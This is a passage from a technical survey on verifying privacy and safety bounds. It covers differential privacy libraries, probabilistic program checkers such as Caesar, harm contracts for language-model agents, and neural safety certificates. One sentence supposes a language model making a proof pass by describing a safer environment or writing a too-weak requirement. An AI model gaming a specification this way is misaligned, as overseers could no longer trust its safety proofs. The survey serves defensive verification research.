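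*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine several models when some may be unsafe and nobody knows which to trust. The combined system tends to give only answers that enough of the models could have produced. For any set of outputs counted as unsafe, its risk is at most a chosen multiple of the average risk of the safest models in the group, and the result extends to harm functions with a cap. The system is still unsafe if all the models are. It may also decline to answer, possibly often, because even harmless language models can assign very different probabilities to the same text.

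## Machine-checked differential privacy software

The proofs in the previous section treat noise as a perfect random draw. Software usually computes noise with floating-point numbers, and rounding can break a mechanism that has been proved private. Ilya Mironov demonstrated this for Laplace noise in 2012. Because of rounding, some noisy results can occur when the true answer is 40 but not when it is 41. Anyone who sees such a result can rule out a database whose answer is 41, so the mechanism is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. Later attacks on privacy software have used both rounding errors and running times.

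### SampCert

*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) presents SampCert, a library that avoids rounding by generating noise using only whole numbers and fractions. It is written in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and has more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers (the programs that turn random bytes into noise) in its differential privacy products.

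One of the samplers for Laplace noise works like this:

1. Toss a coin that shows heads with probability e^(−ε) until it shows tails, and count the heads.
2. Toss a fair coin to choose a plus or minus sign.
3. If the result is "minus zero", start again.

Without the third step, 0 would come up twice as often as it should, because it could have either sign. The result 40 would then be up to 2e^ε times as likely for a true answer of 40 as for 41. For ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.1.

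The first step is a loop with no maximum number of passes. Cutting such a loop off after some number of passes gave only a lower bound on expected harm, but here the probability of each count becomes exact after finitely many passes. For example, the count is 3 only if the loop ends on its fourth pass, so allowing more passes does not change the probability of 3. De Medeiros and colleagues prove this for every count, and then prove that the probabilities add up to 1.

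They also verified a second Laplace sampler that is faster for large amounts of noise. Since both samplers have exactly the same distribution, the software can switch between them without a new privacy proof. For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, the resulting code ran more than twice as fast as an implementation by the algorithm's inventors. Another library, diffprivlib, was faster for small amounts of noise, but it calculates some of its constants in floating point.

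SampCert also has an interface for proving whole queries private. It lists properties that common definitions of privacy share, such as composition, which means that the privacy losses of successive steps add up, and the rule that further processing of an output adds no privacy loss. A proof that uses only these properties works for every definition that has them. With this interface, the privacy proof for a histogram takes fewer than 50 lines. The sparse vector technique needed a separate proof because its low privacy loss does not follow from composition.

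Users still have to trust Lean and the step from Lean to running code. One route adds 57 lines of C++, including a function that reads random bytes from the operating system. Amazon instead translates the samplers into the language Dafny and then into Python. It has not deployed SampCert's queries, partly because its existing queries are part of a highly optimized database, whereas a sampler is easy to replace. The proofs also don't cover running times, which can leak information.

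### Privacy filters

Most analysts use libraries such as OpenDP, which subtract each query's privacy loss from a privacy budget while the program runs. Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues developed Clutch-DP, a logic for verifying such libraries, in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)* (2026). They proved its rules and all their examples in the Rocq proof assistant.

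Clutch-DP treats the privacy budget as a resource. A proof starts with a number of "privacy credits" equal to ε, and can split them up, spend some on noise and keep the rest for later. This makes it possible to verify a privacy filter, which runs a computation only if enough budget is left:

```
1  left := budget;
2  try_run(cost, f) {
3      if (left < cost) { return nothing } else {
4          left := left - cost;
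5          return f()
6      }
7  }
```

The proof compares two runs on adjacent databases. Its invariant is that `left` has the same value r in both runs and that r credits remain.

1. Line 1 makes the invariant true, because the proof starts with `budget` credits.
2. At each call, both runs compare the same two numbers in line 3, so they take the same branch.
3. If the budget is too small, both runs return nothing, and the invariant still holds.
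4. Otherwise, the proof splits the r credits into `cost` and r − `cost`. Line 4 lowers `left` to r − `cost`, which restores the invariant.
5. The other `cost` credits go to the computation `f`. A separate proof must show that they are enough to make its results equal in both runs.

Suppose an analyst wants to count the patients with each of ten diseases. Each rough count adds 0.02 to the privacy loss ε. If a rough count is high, the analyst also runs a precise count, which adds 0.2. Without a filter, the proof has to cover the case where all ten diseases need both counts, which gives ε = 2.2. With a filter, the analyst can set a budget of 1. If three diseases need a precise count, the total loss is 0.8 and every count runs. If more do, the filter may block some counts to keep the total from exceeding 1.

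The filter protects privacy only if the privacy loss stated for each computation is accurate. OpenDP collects a handwritten proof for each part of its library, and a review board checks each proof.

### Caches and interactive queries

Haselwarter and colleagues also verified a cache that stores noisy answers. When an analyst repeats a query, the cache returns the old answer without using any more of the privacy budget, so 100 queries, 12 of them distinct, use 12ε instead of 100ε.

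Another example is an interactive version of Above Threshold, where the analyst can choose each query after seeing the previous answer. As before, the proof spends ε/2 credits on the noisy threshold and reserves the other ε/2 for the queries. If a noisy answer is below the threshold, the proof gets the reserved credits back and can use them for the next query. If it is above, the credits are used up and the search ends.

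The refund is valid because the proof can use either of the two earlier pairings, depending on the answer. Below the threshold it uses the pairing that requires no privacy budget, and above the threshold it uses the one that does. An answer cannot be both above and below the threshold, so the proof needs only the larger of the two amounts, not their sum.

While working on these examples, Haselwarter and colleagues found a bug in EasyCrypt's rule for Laplace noise. A user had accidentally relied on the bug in a privacy proof. EasyCrypt users have to trust the code that implements its privacy rules, whereas Rocq checks a proof of every rule in Clutch-DP.

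Clutch-DP assumes a perfect sampler for Laplace noise, so it does not rule out the rounding errors that SampCert avoids. Haselwarter and colleagues hope to add verified samplers. They verified programs written in their own small language, not OpenDP's Python code. Their software package, *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*, includes OCaml versions of some programs for testing, but they have not proved that these match the verified programs.

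### Finding proofs automatically

SampCert and Clutch-DP require people to write the proofs. Other tools are designed to automate this for short mechanisms. In *LightDP* (2016), the programmer states how far some values may differ between two runs, and the tool works out many of the others. An SMT solver, a program that decides many logical formulas about numbers, checks that both runs take the same branches. The tool also turns the program into one without randomness that tracks the privacy loss, as in the earlier proofs in Hoare logic.

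*CheckDP* (2020) automates the search for the pairing. It starts with the same noise in both runs and looks for an input on which this pairing fails. It then looks for a pairing that works for all the inputs found so far, and repeats these two steps. If none exists, it searches for a single input on which every pairing fails and tries to turn it into a counterexample.

The tool proved nine correct mechanisms private in at most 70 seconds each, and found counterexamples for nine faulty ones in at most 15 seconds each. For the sparse vector technique, it found the same pairing used in the handwritten proof in 6.2 seconds. One of the faulty mechanisms was private for ε = 1.1 but not for the claimed ε = 1. Two tools that rely on sampling missed this error.

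### Refuting privacy claims

Like a bound on expected harm, ε-differential privacy limits an expected value. The expected value of any non-negative function of a program's output can be at most e^ε times its expected value on an adjacent database, so a single function that exceeds this limit shows that the program is not ε-differentially private. *SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić, 2026) presents a tool that searches for such a function along with two adjacent inputs. The tool proves a lower bound on one expected value and an upper bound on the other, using invariants like those used to bound expected harm.

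A function that is 1 for the answer "yes" and 0 for "no" is enough to refute any claim that randomized response is ε-differentially private with ε below ln 3. Its expected value is 3/4 when the true answer is "yes" and 1/4 when it is "no", a ratio of 3.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested SuperDP on 15 programs. On 13 of them, no other tool correctly refuted a larger ε. SuperDP took 131 seconds on one of these, SmartSum, and less than 3 seconds on each of the other 12. It timed out after five minutes on the remaining two programs, the sparse vector technique and the program that picks the option with the highest noisy score. Both branch on comparisons with Laplace noise, and SuperDP's polynomial invariants cannot easily represent the probabilities of those branches.

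One test program almost always returns 0, and reveals something about its input with probability at most one in a million. SuperDP took 0.1 seconds to show that the program is not private, but StatDP, which runs a program many times and compares the results, failed to show this.

The tests also exposed wrong answers from the older tools. CheckDP reported that randomized response violates differential privacy even for ε = 15, an error that Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to a bug in how the tool checks its counterexamples. To run this test, they had to rewrite the coin tosses as comparisons with Laplace noise, the only kind of randomness that CheckDP accepts. StatDP rejected a true claim about a mechanism with geometric noise.

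### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is harder to handle automatically because its probabilities involve integrals with no simple formula. Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions*, calculate these integrals to any desired precision for programs without loops that have finitely many inputs and outputs. For a given ε and two adjacent inputs, the smallest possible δ is the sum of

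max(0, P₁(o) − e^ε · P₂(o))

over all outputs o. Their tool, DiPApprox, calculates an interval that contains this sum. If the claimed δ lies above the interval, the claim is true for that pair, and if it lies below, the claim is false. Otherwise, the tool can try again with higher precision. This never settles the matter if δ exactly equals the sum, but for each program and ε there are only finitely many such values of δ.

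The main obstacle is the size of the input. These tests used inputs made up of zeros and ones:

| Program | Input length | Time for one pair | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse vector technique | 5 | 7.9 s | 76.7 s |
| Sparse vector technique | 25 | 441 s | out of memory |
| Highest noisy score | 4 | 37.8 s | 303 s |

With five scores, the last program exceeded the ten-minute limit even for one pair.

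### Which databases count as adjacent

A privacy proof also depends on which databases count as adjacent, and a proof assistant cannot check whether this choice is right. In SampCert, a database is a list, and two lists are adjacent if one has an extra row. If a hospital stores one row per visit, the guarantee applies to each visit rather than to each patient. If ε = 0.1 and a patient has 20 visits, removing all of that patient's rows takes 20 steps, so an event can become up to e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

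The choice of which databases count as adjacent matters even if each person has only one row. Suppose a program adds Laplace noise with parameter ε to each bar of a histogram. Adding or removing a row changes one bar, so the program is ε-differentially private. If adjacent databases differ by *changing* one row, two bars can change and the privacy level is 2ε. Clutch-DP requires users to state which databases they consider adjacent.

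### What a bound on harm would need

These projects benefited from a short definition that most of the field accepts and that requires no model of the people who read the output. The requirement wp(C, harm) ≤ c is just as short, but C includes a world model, and people may disagree about that model and about what counts as harm. A specification can avoid much of this problem by limiting how much more likely any event becomes than under a baseline policy, if there is a baseline that people trust.

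Privacy mechanisms also get their randomness from a few small samplers that engineers can verify completely, but the maintenance agent's damage probability of 0.02 is an estimate of how a database behaves. Lean could check the calculation of an expected harm of 0.025 from that estimate, but not the estimate itself. A policy's own random choices are more like privacy noise, so one could verify a quantilizer's sampler much as de Medeiros and colleagues verified theirs.

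Composition carries over better to expected harm. A filter can give an agent a harm budget c and allow an action only if the remaining budget covers an upper bound on the action's expected harm. Each action then lowers the remaining budget by at least as much as it raises harm on average. The sum of the harm so far and the remaining budget is therefore an invariant, so total expected harm is at most c.

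Such a filter can be very cautious. With c = 0.03, it would allow policy A only one attempt, at 0.02 per attempt, although A's expected harm is 0.025 with no limit on attempts. The upper bound for each action must also hold in whatever state earlier actions leave, which again requires a world model. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair may also do damage, whereas refusing a query reveals nothing new.

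Finally, SampCert and Clutch-DP verify programs that were written with proofs in mind. SampCert's samplers, for example, use a language with only four basic operations. Although a neural network's weights are not written this way, engineers can write a harm filter with proofs in mind, and the filter's proof would not depend on how the network chooses its actions.

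## What can be automated

People wrote the proofs behind SampCert and Clutch-DP, and the bound of 0.025 for policy A depends on an invariant that someone had to guess. No tool given only a program and a requirement can determine correctly, for every program, whether it meets the requirement. Existing tools either need the user to supply an invariant or accept only certain kinds of programs.

### What no algorithm can decide

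Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. A computer can still confirm every "yes" by running the program until it halts. *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) showed that some questions about probabilistic programs are harder than this halting problem. One ranks these questions by imagining an "oracle", a device that can always determine whether an ordinary program halts on a given input.

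| Question, for one starting state | When the answer is "yes" | Can a computer confirm every "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expected harm above q? | After some number of steps, the finished runs already contribute more than q | Yes |
| Is the expected harm below q? | The finished runs stay below q by some fixed margin, however many steps one allows | Only with the oracle |
| Is the expected harm exactly q? | The finished runs never contribute more than q but get as close to it as one likes | No, even with the oracle |
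| Does the program stop with probability 1? | The probability of having stopped gets as close to 1 as one likes | No, even with the oracle |

Kaminski proves the result for upper bounds by turning a question about an ordinary program Q into one about expected harm. He constructs a probabilistic program that works like this:

1. Pick two whole numbers i and k independently. Each value n, starting from 0, has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
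2. Run Q on the i-th of its possible inputs for k steps.
3. If Q halts after exactly k steps, set `harm` to 2ᵏ⁺¹. Otherwise, set it to 0.

The value 2ᵏ⁺¹ cancels the probability of picking k, so each input i on which Q halts contributes 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ to the expected harm. The total is 1 if Q halts on every input and less than 1 if it runs forever on any input. A method that could confirm every true upper bound could therefore confirm that Q runs forever on some input, which no algorithm can do in general.

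The proof for termination is similar. The program picks i at random and runs Q on the i-th input without a time limit, so the program stops with probability 1 if and only if Q halts on every input.

These results rule out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program can still be easy to analyse, as the maintenance agent's loop is.

### Why upper bounds are still easier to prove

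Upper bounds are harder than lower bounds in this ranking, but Park induction gives them the simpler proof rule. In 2019, Kaminski knew of no explanation for this mismatch. He conjectured that upper bounds would still be harder to decide if both kinds of bound had to hold for every starting state.

Much of the paradox disappears if we separate finding a candidate bound from verifying it, as Hark and colleagues do. The ranking covers both tasks, because the computer starts with only the program and the number q. Park induction covers only verification. The hard part is finding the invariant. Because an invariant summarizes what happens over any number of passes through the loop, verifying it requires checking only one pass.

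To prove a lower bound q at one starting state, a computer has almost nothing to search for. It can try one pass, then two, and so on, until the total exceeds q, though this can take very long. A short proof for all starting states again needs an invariant, plus conditions that rule out false bounds. One of the conditions described earlier is that the expected number of passes is finite, and Kaminski proves that deciding this for one starting state is as hard as deciding an upper bound.

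### One run of Caesar

Caesar is an open-source tool that checks invariants automatically. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023), in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it together with HeyVL, a language for writing down programs, requirements and proof rules. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe the current version. Their main example is a protocol that sends a file as a series of packets over an unreliable channel. Each attempt to send a packet fails with probability 0.01, and the sender gives up after `maxTries` failures in a row. In the notation used so far, one can write it like this:

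```
1  sent := 0;
2  fail := 0;
3  while (sent < packets and fail < maxTries) {
4      { fail := fail + 1 } [0.01] { sent := sent + 1; fail := 0 }
5  }
```

The transfer has failed if the program ends with fail = maxTries. The requirement is that this happens with probability at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^packets.

A packet is lost only if all its attempts fail, which has probability 0.01^maxTries, and the file arrives only if no packet is lost. For 100 packets, the bound on the probability that the file fails to arrive is about 0.63 with one attempt per packet, 0.00995 with two and 0.0001 with three.

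The user also supplies an invariant. While the loop is running, one that works is

I = 1 − (1 − 0.01^(maxTries − fail)) · (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^(packets − sent − 1).

The first factor in the product is the probability that the current packet still gets through, and the second is the probability that all later ones do. When the loop ends, I is 1 if the transfer failed and 0 otherwise.

Caesar then takes these steps:

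1. It replaces the loop with HeyVL statements that encode Park induction, because the core of HeyVL has no loops.
2. It works backwards through the program to produce a formula. The main part requires that 0.01 times the value of I after a failed attempt, plus 0.99 times its value after a successful one, is at most I.
3. It simplifies the formula, for example by removing branches that no state can reach.
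4. It passes the formula to the SMT solver Z3, which looks for a state that violates it.

If Z3 shows that no such state exists, the bound is proved for every number of packets and attempts. If Z3 finds one, Caesar reports it as a counterexample. Z3 can also stop without an answer.

Powers with a variable exponent are one reason Z3 may fail to reach an answer. The user can define them with two rules, 0.01⁰ = 1 and 0.01ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.01 · 0.01ⁿ, but Z3 could apply the second rule forever. Caesar has an option to limit how often Z3 applies such rules. If the program and the expectations use only linear arithmetic, as in the proof for policy A, the check is decidable.

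Caesar solves most of its original benchmarks within 0.1 seconds, according to *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*. The 2026 paper reports no new timings, because running time depends heavily on the program and the proof rule, and the field has no stable set of benchmarks.

### When the check fails

A failed check may mean only that the invariant is unsuitable. For example, if a user guesses harm + 0.025 as the invariant for policy A and forgets the condition [done = 0], one pass gives harm + 0.045 in unfinished states, which exceeds the guess, so the check fails.

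Caesar can repair some guesses like this one through *k*-induction. For k = 2, it works as follows:

1. Apply Φ to the guess. The result is harm + 0.045 in unfinished states and `harm` in finished ones.
2. In each state, take the smaller of this result and the guess. This gives harm + 0.025 in unfinished states and `harm` in finished ones.
3. Apply Φ again. The result is unchanged, so it is nowhere above the guess, and the bound holds.

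The second step has produced the correct invariant. A larger k repeats the first two steps more times, which can prove more bounds, but some true bounds cannot be proved this way for any k.

Caesar can refute a false upper bound by unrolling the loop, so that it counts only runs with up to a fixed number of passes. If the bound is false, some number of passes is enough to exceed it.

A counterexample from Z3 is only a starting state, so it does not show which part of the program caused the problem. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) describes Brutus, an added component that removes statements to find which ones matter. In one example, two fair coins produce a random number from 0 to 3, and the user claims that the number is at least 2 with probability at most 1/3. The true probability is 1/2. Deleting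 the assignment that sets the second coin to 0 does not remove the error, so the user can ignore that branch.

Brutus also examines successful proofs. In a network example, a packet takes one of two routes with equal probability. The first route loses no packets and the second loses 0.05% of them. The success rate must be at least 99%. Each route meets this requirement by itself, so the proof still works without a stated probability for the choice of route. For a world model, this kind of analysis would show that a bound does not depend on a particular estimate.

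A third example is a faulty program meant to select one of n items with equal probability. The user verifies that it selects each item with probability *at most* 1/n. This is true, but for n = 100 the program selects the first item with probability only about 0.004, and more than a third of the time it selects nothing. Brutus finds that a single pass through the loop would also meet the requirement, which suggests that the requirement is too weak. A safety specification can be too weak in the same way, and a successful proof alone would not reveal it.

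### Errors in the proof rules

Researchers can add new proof rules to Caesar by writing them in HeyVL. If they encode an invalid rule, Caesar can prove false statements. For example, with a rule that simply reversed Park induction, Caesar would accept the false lower bound of 1.025 for policy A. The current version of Caesar warns users when they combine its built-in rules unsoundly, but a new encoding needs its own proof of correctness.

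Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, made such proofs possible in Lean. Starting from Lean's existing probability theory library, they formalized Markov decision processes, then the weakest preexpectation calculus, and finally HeyVL. They proved the correctness of several encodings from the 2023 paper that previously had only informal proof sketches. They also improved the encoding for loops so that variables the loop never changes no longer have to be part of the check, which lets Caesar verify some loops it could not verify before.

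In one of Bøving and Matheja's examples, a loop either halves a number y or lowers it by 1, with equal probability, until it reaches 0. The expected number of passes must be at most y plus the binary logarithm of y. To prove this, Caesar needs extra facts about logarithms, possibly as unproved axioms. The Lean proof is about 11 lines long and needs no such axioms. However, Bøving and Matheja verified the language and its rules, not Caesar's code or Z3.

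### Finding invariants

The usual way to automate the search is to fix the form of the invariant and solve for its coefficients. The calculation for policy A did this with the template harm + c · [done = 0]. *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (Haase, Batz et al., 2026) reviews many methods of this kind, including ones for linear and polynomial templates. Some methods instead propose an invariant, look for a state where it fails, add that state to the constraints, and repeat. A template method can find only invariants that fit its template, so a failed search does not show that the bound is false.

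Moment methods avoid guessing an invariant by tracking averages from one pass to the next. For policy A, let u(n) be the probability that the job is unfinished after n attempts, and h(n) the expected number of damaged records by then. These satisfy

u(n + 1) = 0.2 · u(n) and h(n + 1) = h(n) + 0.02 · u(n).

Since u(0) = 1 and h(0) = 0, the solution is h(n) = 0.025 · (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which approaches 0.025. Tools such as Polar solve such equations automatically and can also compute averages of squares and higher powers. The method works well when the averages after each pass depend on only finitely many averages from before it. If the chance of damage depended on `harm` in a complicated way, each equation might introduce another unknown average, and the list of equations might never end.

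Haase and colleagues compute the whole distribution of outcomes. They represent it as a generating function, in which the coefficient of Hⁿ is the probability of ending with harm n. For policy A, let U be the function whose coefficient of Hⁿ is the expected number of times the loop begins a pass with n damaged records. Then

U = 1 + 0.2 · (0.98 + 0.02H) · U.

The 1 is for the first pass, which begins with no damage. After that, each pass leaves the job unfinished with probability 0.2 and adds a damaged record with probability 0.02. Solving for U gives 1/(0.804 − 0.004H). Multiplying by 0.8 · (0.98 + 0.02H), for the attempt that finishes the job, gives the final distribution:

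(0.784 + 0.016H) / (0.804 − 0.004H) = 0.9751 + 0.0248H + 0.0001H² + …

This fraction gives every quantity calculated earlier for policy A. Its value at H = 0 is the probability of no damage, and its slope at H = 1 is the expected harm. It also gives the exact probability of any other number of damaged records.

For more complicated loops, the tool tries fractions with unknown coefficients, starting with the simplest. If a suitable fraction exists, the search eventually reaches it, but the tool must also confirm that no coefficient in the fraction's expansion is negative, and it has only partial tests for this. It solved 10 of 12 small loops, seven of them without a template from the user. The slowest took 6.7 seconds. One failure was a loop whose correct answer contains an infinite value, and in the other the tests for negative coefficients were inconclusive. The method requires variables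 to hold non-negative whole numbers and loop conditions to compare variables only with constants.

### Formulas that grow too large

Even with a good invariant, a program with many branches can produce a formula too large to check. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin for each positive number in an array of N numbers and sets x to 0 if the coin shows heads. Each positive number halves the expected final value of x. A formula that lists every combination of positive and non-positive entries has 2ᴺ cases, over a million for N = 20. But only the number of positive entries matters, so these cases give only 21 different results.

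*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* uses this kind of repetition to store formulas compactly. A decision diagram is like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Here, each question is whether the next entry is positive, and branches with the same number of positive entries so far lead to the same next question. For N = 20, 210 questions are enough. An SMT solver also removes branches that no state can reach. In one example, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

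The resulting tool, DDSolve, verified a resource-sharing protocol with 25 participants, where earlier tools had managed 5. For programs with arrays, the limit rose from 5 entries to hundreds. Caesar was still faster on some tests, mostly because DDSolve spent a long time on a few attempts to remove branches. Invariants with nonlinear arithmetic often cause the same problem. For proofs by induction, the user also has to rewrite nested loops as a single loop.

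Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm need no invariant. They build a model of all reachable states and calculate the expected values directly, which works only if there are finitely many states. The maintenance agent's program has infinitely many, because `harm` has no upper limit. If the program counts damage with reward statements instead, `harm` is no longer part of the state, and the loop reduces to the single equation X = 0.02 + 0.2X, whose solution is again 0.025.

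Caesar can now translate some HeyVL programs into a form that Storm accepts. If a program has infinitely many states, Storm can explore some of them and give a bound. The main obstacle for finite programs is size, since ten variables with 100 possible values each allow up to 10²⁰ states. Storm can also store its models as decision diagrams. With enough processor threads, DDSolve was clearly faster than Storm with decision diagrams on two of three families of test programs, and neither was clearly faster on the third.

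Continuous random values need another approximation. The method of slices mentioned earlier replaces an integral with a sum, so Caesar can treat the random choice as a finite one. Suppose a sensor error x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and causes harm x². The expected harm is 1/3. With 10 slices, taking the lowest harm in each slice gives a lower bound of 0.285, and taking the highest gives an upper bound of 0.385. With 100 slices, the bounds are about 0.328 and 0.338. Several noisy sensors would multiply the number of cases. Schröer and colleagues expect continuous distributions to be a particular challenge in machine learning software.

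### Language models

Finding invariants is a promising task for language models because invariants are hard to find but often easy to check. If a model proposes a wrong invariant, Caesar rejects it, and only time is lost. The 2026 paper on Caesar by Schröer and colleagues lists discovering invariants with language models as future work.

Language models could also do much of the work of writing the Lean proofs that Caesar's automatic checks cannot replace, such as the one about logarithms. Nobody would have to trust the model, because Lean checks every step. Bøving and Matheja did not use language models to write their proofs.

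Axioms require more care. If a model gives Caesar a false axiom about logarithms or powers, Z3 may use it to prove a false bound. Lean avoids this problem if the model must prove each fact from the existing library.

If a language model writes the world model and the requirement as well as the invariant, it can make a proof succeed by describing an environment that is safer than the real one or by writing a requirement that is too weak. People would then have less work on the proof, but they would still have to review the statement it proves.

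## Learned policies and realistic environments

The maintenance agent's policy is one line of its program. In most modern AI systems, a neural network chooses the actions, and writing it as a program takes billions of multiplications and additions. The rules for weakest preexpectations apply to such a program, but the formula they produce is at least as unwieldy as the network. A ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it acts as an `if` statement. A network with 100 of these neurons can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of branches, or about 10³⁰.

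An agent also calls its network many times, so a proof about the agent needs a loop invariant. Policy A had a short one because the risk of each attempt depended only on the method. The risk of a command from a language model can depend on every word in the model's input so far, and nobody knows a short formula for that risk.

Some small networks are readable. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without the usual training. One building block is relu(x − c + 1) − relu(x − c), where relu(z) is the output of a ReLU neuron with input z. For whole numbers this equals 1 if x is at least c and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can represent a condition such as "fuel is at least 3". There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce weights with such a tidy structure.

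### A contract in place of the network

The workaround is to leave the network out of the proof and rely on a contract about its outputs. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes calls to language models with Hoare-style contracts, in which preconditions limit when a program may make the call and postconditions limit which replies it accepts. Code can enforce some postconditions, such as that the reply names an existing tool. It is harder to tell in advance whether a command will damage anything, so a contract about harm usually requires that the network issue a damaging command with probability at most p in every state that satisfies some condition G.

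Suppose the postexpectation is at most g after a harmless command and at most b after a damaging one, where b ≥ g. Under this contract, the preexpectation of the call is then at most (1 − p) · g + p · b in states that satisfy G. This is the highest value possible for any network that meets the contract.

Suppose a language model takes over the maintenance job, and each pass through the loop calls it once and runs the resulting command. Each pass adds at most p to the expected number of damaged records and finishes the job with probability at least q. The invariant harm + c · [done = 0] passes the check if p + (1 − q) · c ≤ c, so the bound for the whole job is p/q, as it was for policies A, B and C. This bound holds however damage and failure to finish are related, because expected values add even when the quantities are dependent.

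Without the contract about finishing, there is no bound, because an agent that never finishes can keep running the risk forever. A limit of N calls would also give a bound, N · p. If one damaging command can delete up to 1,000 records, these bounds have to be 1,000 times higher.

The contracts must hold in every state the loop can reach, including states that earlier mistakes produced. Suppose a model never damages a record on its first attempt at a job, damages one with probability 0.1 on each later attempt, and finishes the job with probability 0.8 on every attempt. Testing only first attempts would give a damage rate of 0. But the model makes an average of 0.25 later attempts per job, so its expected harm is 0.025, the same as policy A's.

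Different parts of a system can have their own contracts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three for a robot controlled by a language model: its plan follows the instructions and rules, its surroundings are ones it may operate in, and its movements stay within physical limits. If each contract holds with probability 0.99, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.03, the sum of their failure probabilities, so all three hold together with probability at least 0.97. This is true even if the failures are not independent. If one knows the probability that each contract holds given that the earlier ones do, multiplying these probabilities gives the exact value. When each is 0.99, the product is about 0.9703, only slightly above the simpler bound.

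If the same language model serves several layers, a single flaw can break several contracts at once. Bensalem and colleagues note that the bound is then too pessimistic but still valid. If the three contracts only ever fail together, the true probability is 0.99. But shared flaws are dangerous for redundant safeguards. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks together let through 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if they miss the same attacks.

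### What a contract costs

For a large network, developers have to estimate p, the probability of harm per trial, by testing. The probability of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out rates above p with 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials without harm.

| Harm rate per action | Harm-free trials needed | Probability of any harm in a million independent actions |
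|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | almost 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 0.01 |

A test plan that tolerates one harmful trial needs about 4.7 million trials to certify a rate of 10⁻⁶.

Millions of trials may be feasible in simulation. At one minute each, 3 million trials take 5.7 years on one machine but two days on 1,000. Someone also has to determine whether each trial caused harm. If that check misses half of all harms, the upper bound on the harm rate that the tests support doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

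The trials also have to be independent, and the steps of a single run are not, because each step depends on what the model has already read and written. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that standard sampling theory does not directly apply to these steps. Testers can instead count each complete run as one trial, but then they need 3 million runs. They also have to start again whenever the developer updates the model.

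A certified failure rate holds only for the mix of situations in the tests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a model's failure probability as a weighted average over areas of use. Suppose a model fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on routine jobs and 10⁻³ on jobs with corrupted data. If 0.1% of jobs involve corrupted data, the overall rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If that share rose to 10%, the rate would be about 10⁻⁴. An attacker who corrupted the data every time could raise it to 10⁻³.

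### Neural certificates for controllers

For pendulums, aircraft and simple robots, engineers often have equations that describe how the system moves. They can then prove a bound for all states instead of testing a sample. The proof uses a supermartingale certificate, a function V of the state with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
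- V falls on average until the system reaches its goal or becomes unsafe.

The function V/β then satisfies the condition of Park induction for the probability of ever becoming unsafe, so this probability is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.95.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a neural network as V. They divide the state space into cells, calculate limits on V and its average change within each cell, and train the network until no cell violates a condition. They can train a neural controller at the same time. These are their run times for a probability of 0.95:

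| Task | State dimensions | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a standard random process | 3 | 11 minutes |
| Certificate for a standard random process | 4 | 71 minutes |
| Certificate for a standard random process | 5 | 32 hours |
| Controller and certificate for a pendulum | 2 | 5 minutes |
| Controller and certificate for a tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 23 hours |

The five-dimensional case needed 342,208 cells. To handle more dimensions, Kong and colleagues impose the conditions only at a million randomly chosen states. For a ten-dimensional process, this takes 94 seconds and establishes with very high confidence that the conditions hold in all but about 0.013% of the state space. But the safety bound follows only if the conditions hold everywhere, because a process can pass through even a small region where they fail on its way to an accident.

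*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) reaches much higher probabilities for policies trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A probability of 0.999999 requires V to rise from 1 to a million, but its logarithm only from 0 to about 14, which is easier for a network to represent. One three-dimensional task took about eight minutes, whereas testing would need about 3 million trials to support the same probability.

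*Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, November 2026) reports certificates for systems with one to eight dimensions. The certificates are polynomials instead of neural networks, and the equations of motion must also be polynomials or have suitable approximations. Using a separate polynomial for each time step gives tighter bounds than a single V, and computing them one after another keeps each calculation small. The number of terms still grows quickly with the dimension. A polynomial of degree 4 can have 15 terms in two variables and 495 in eight.

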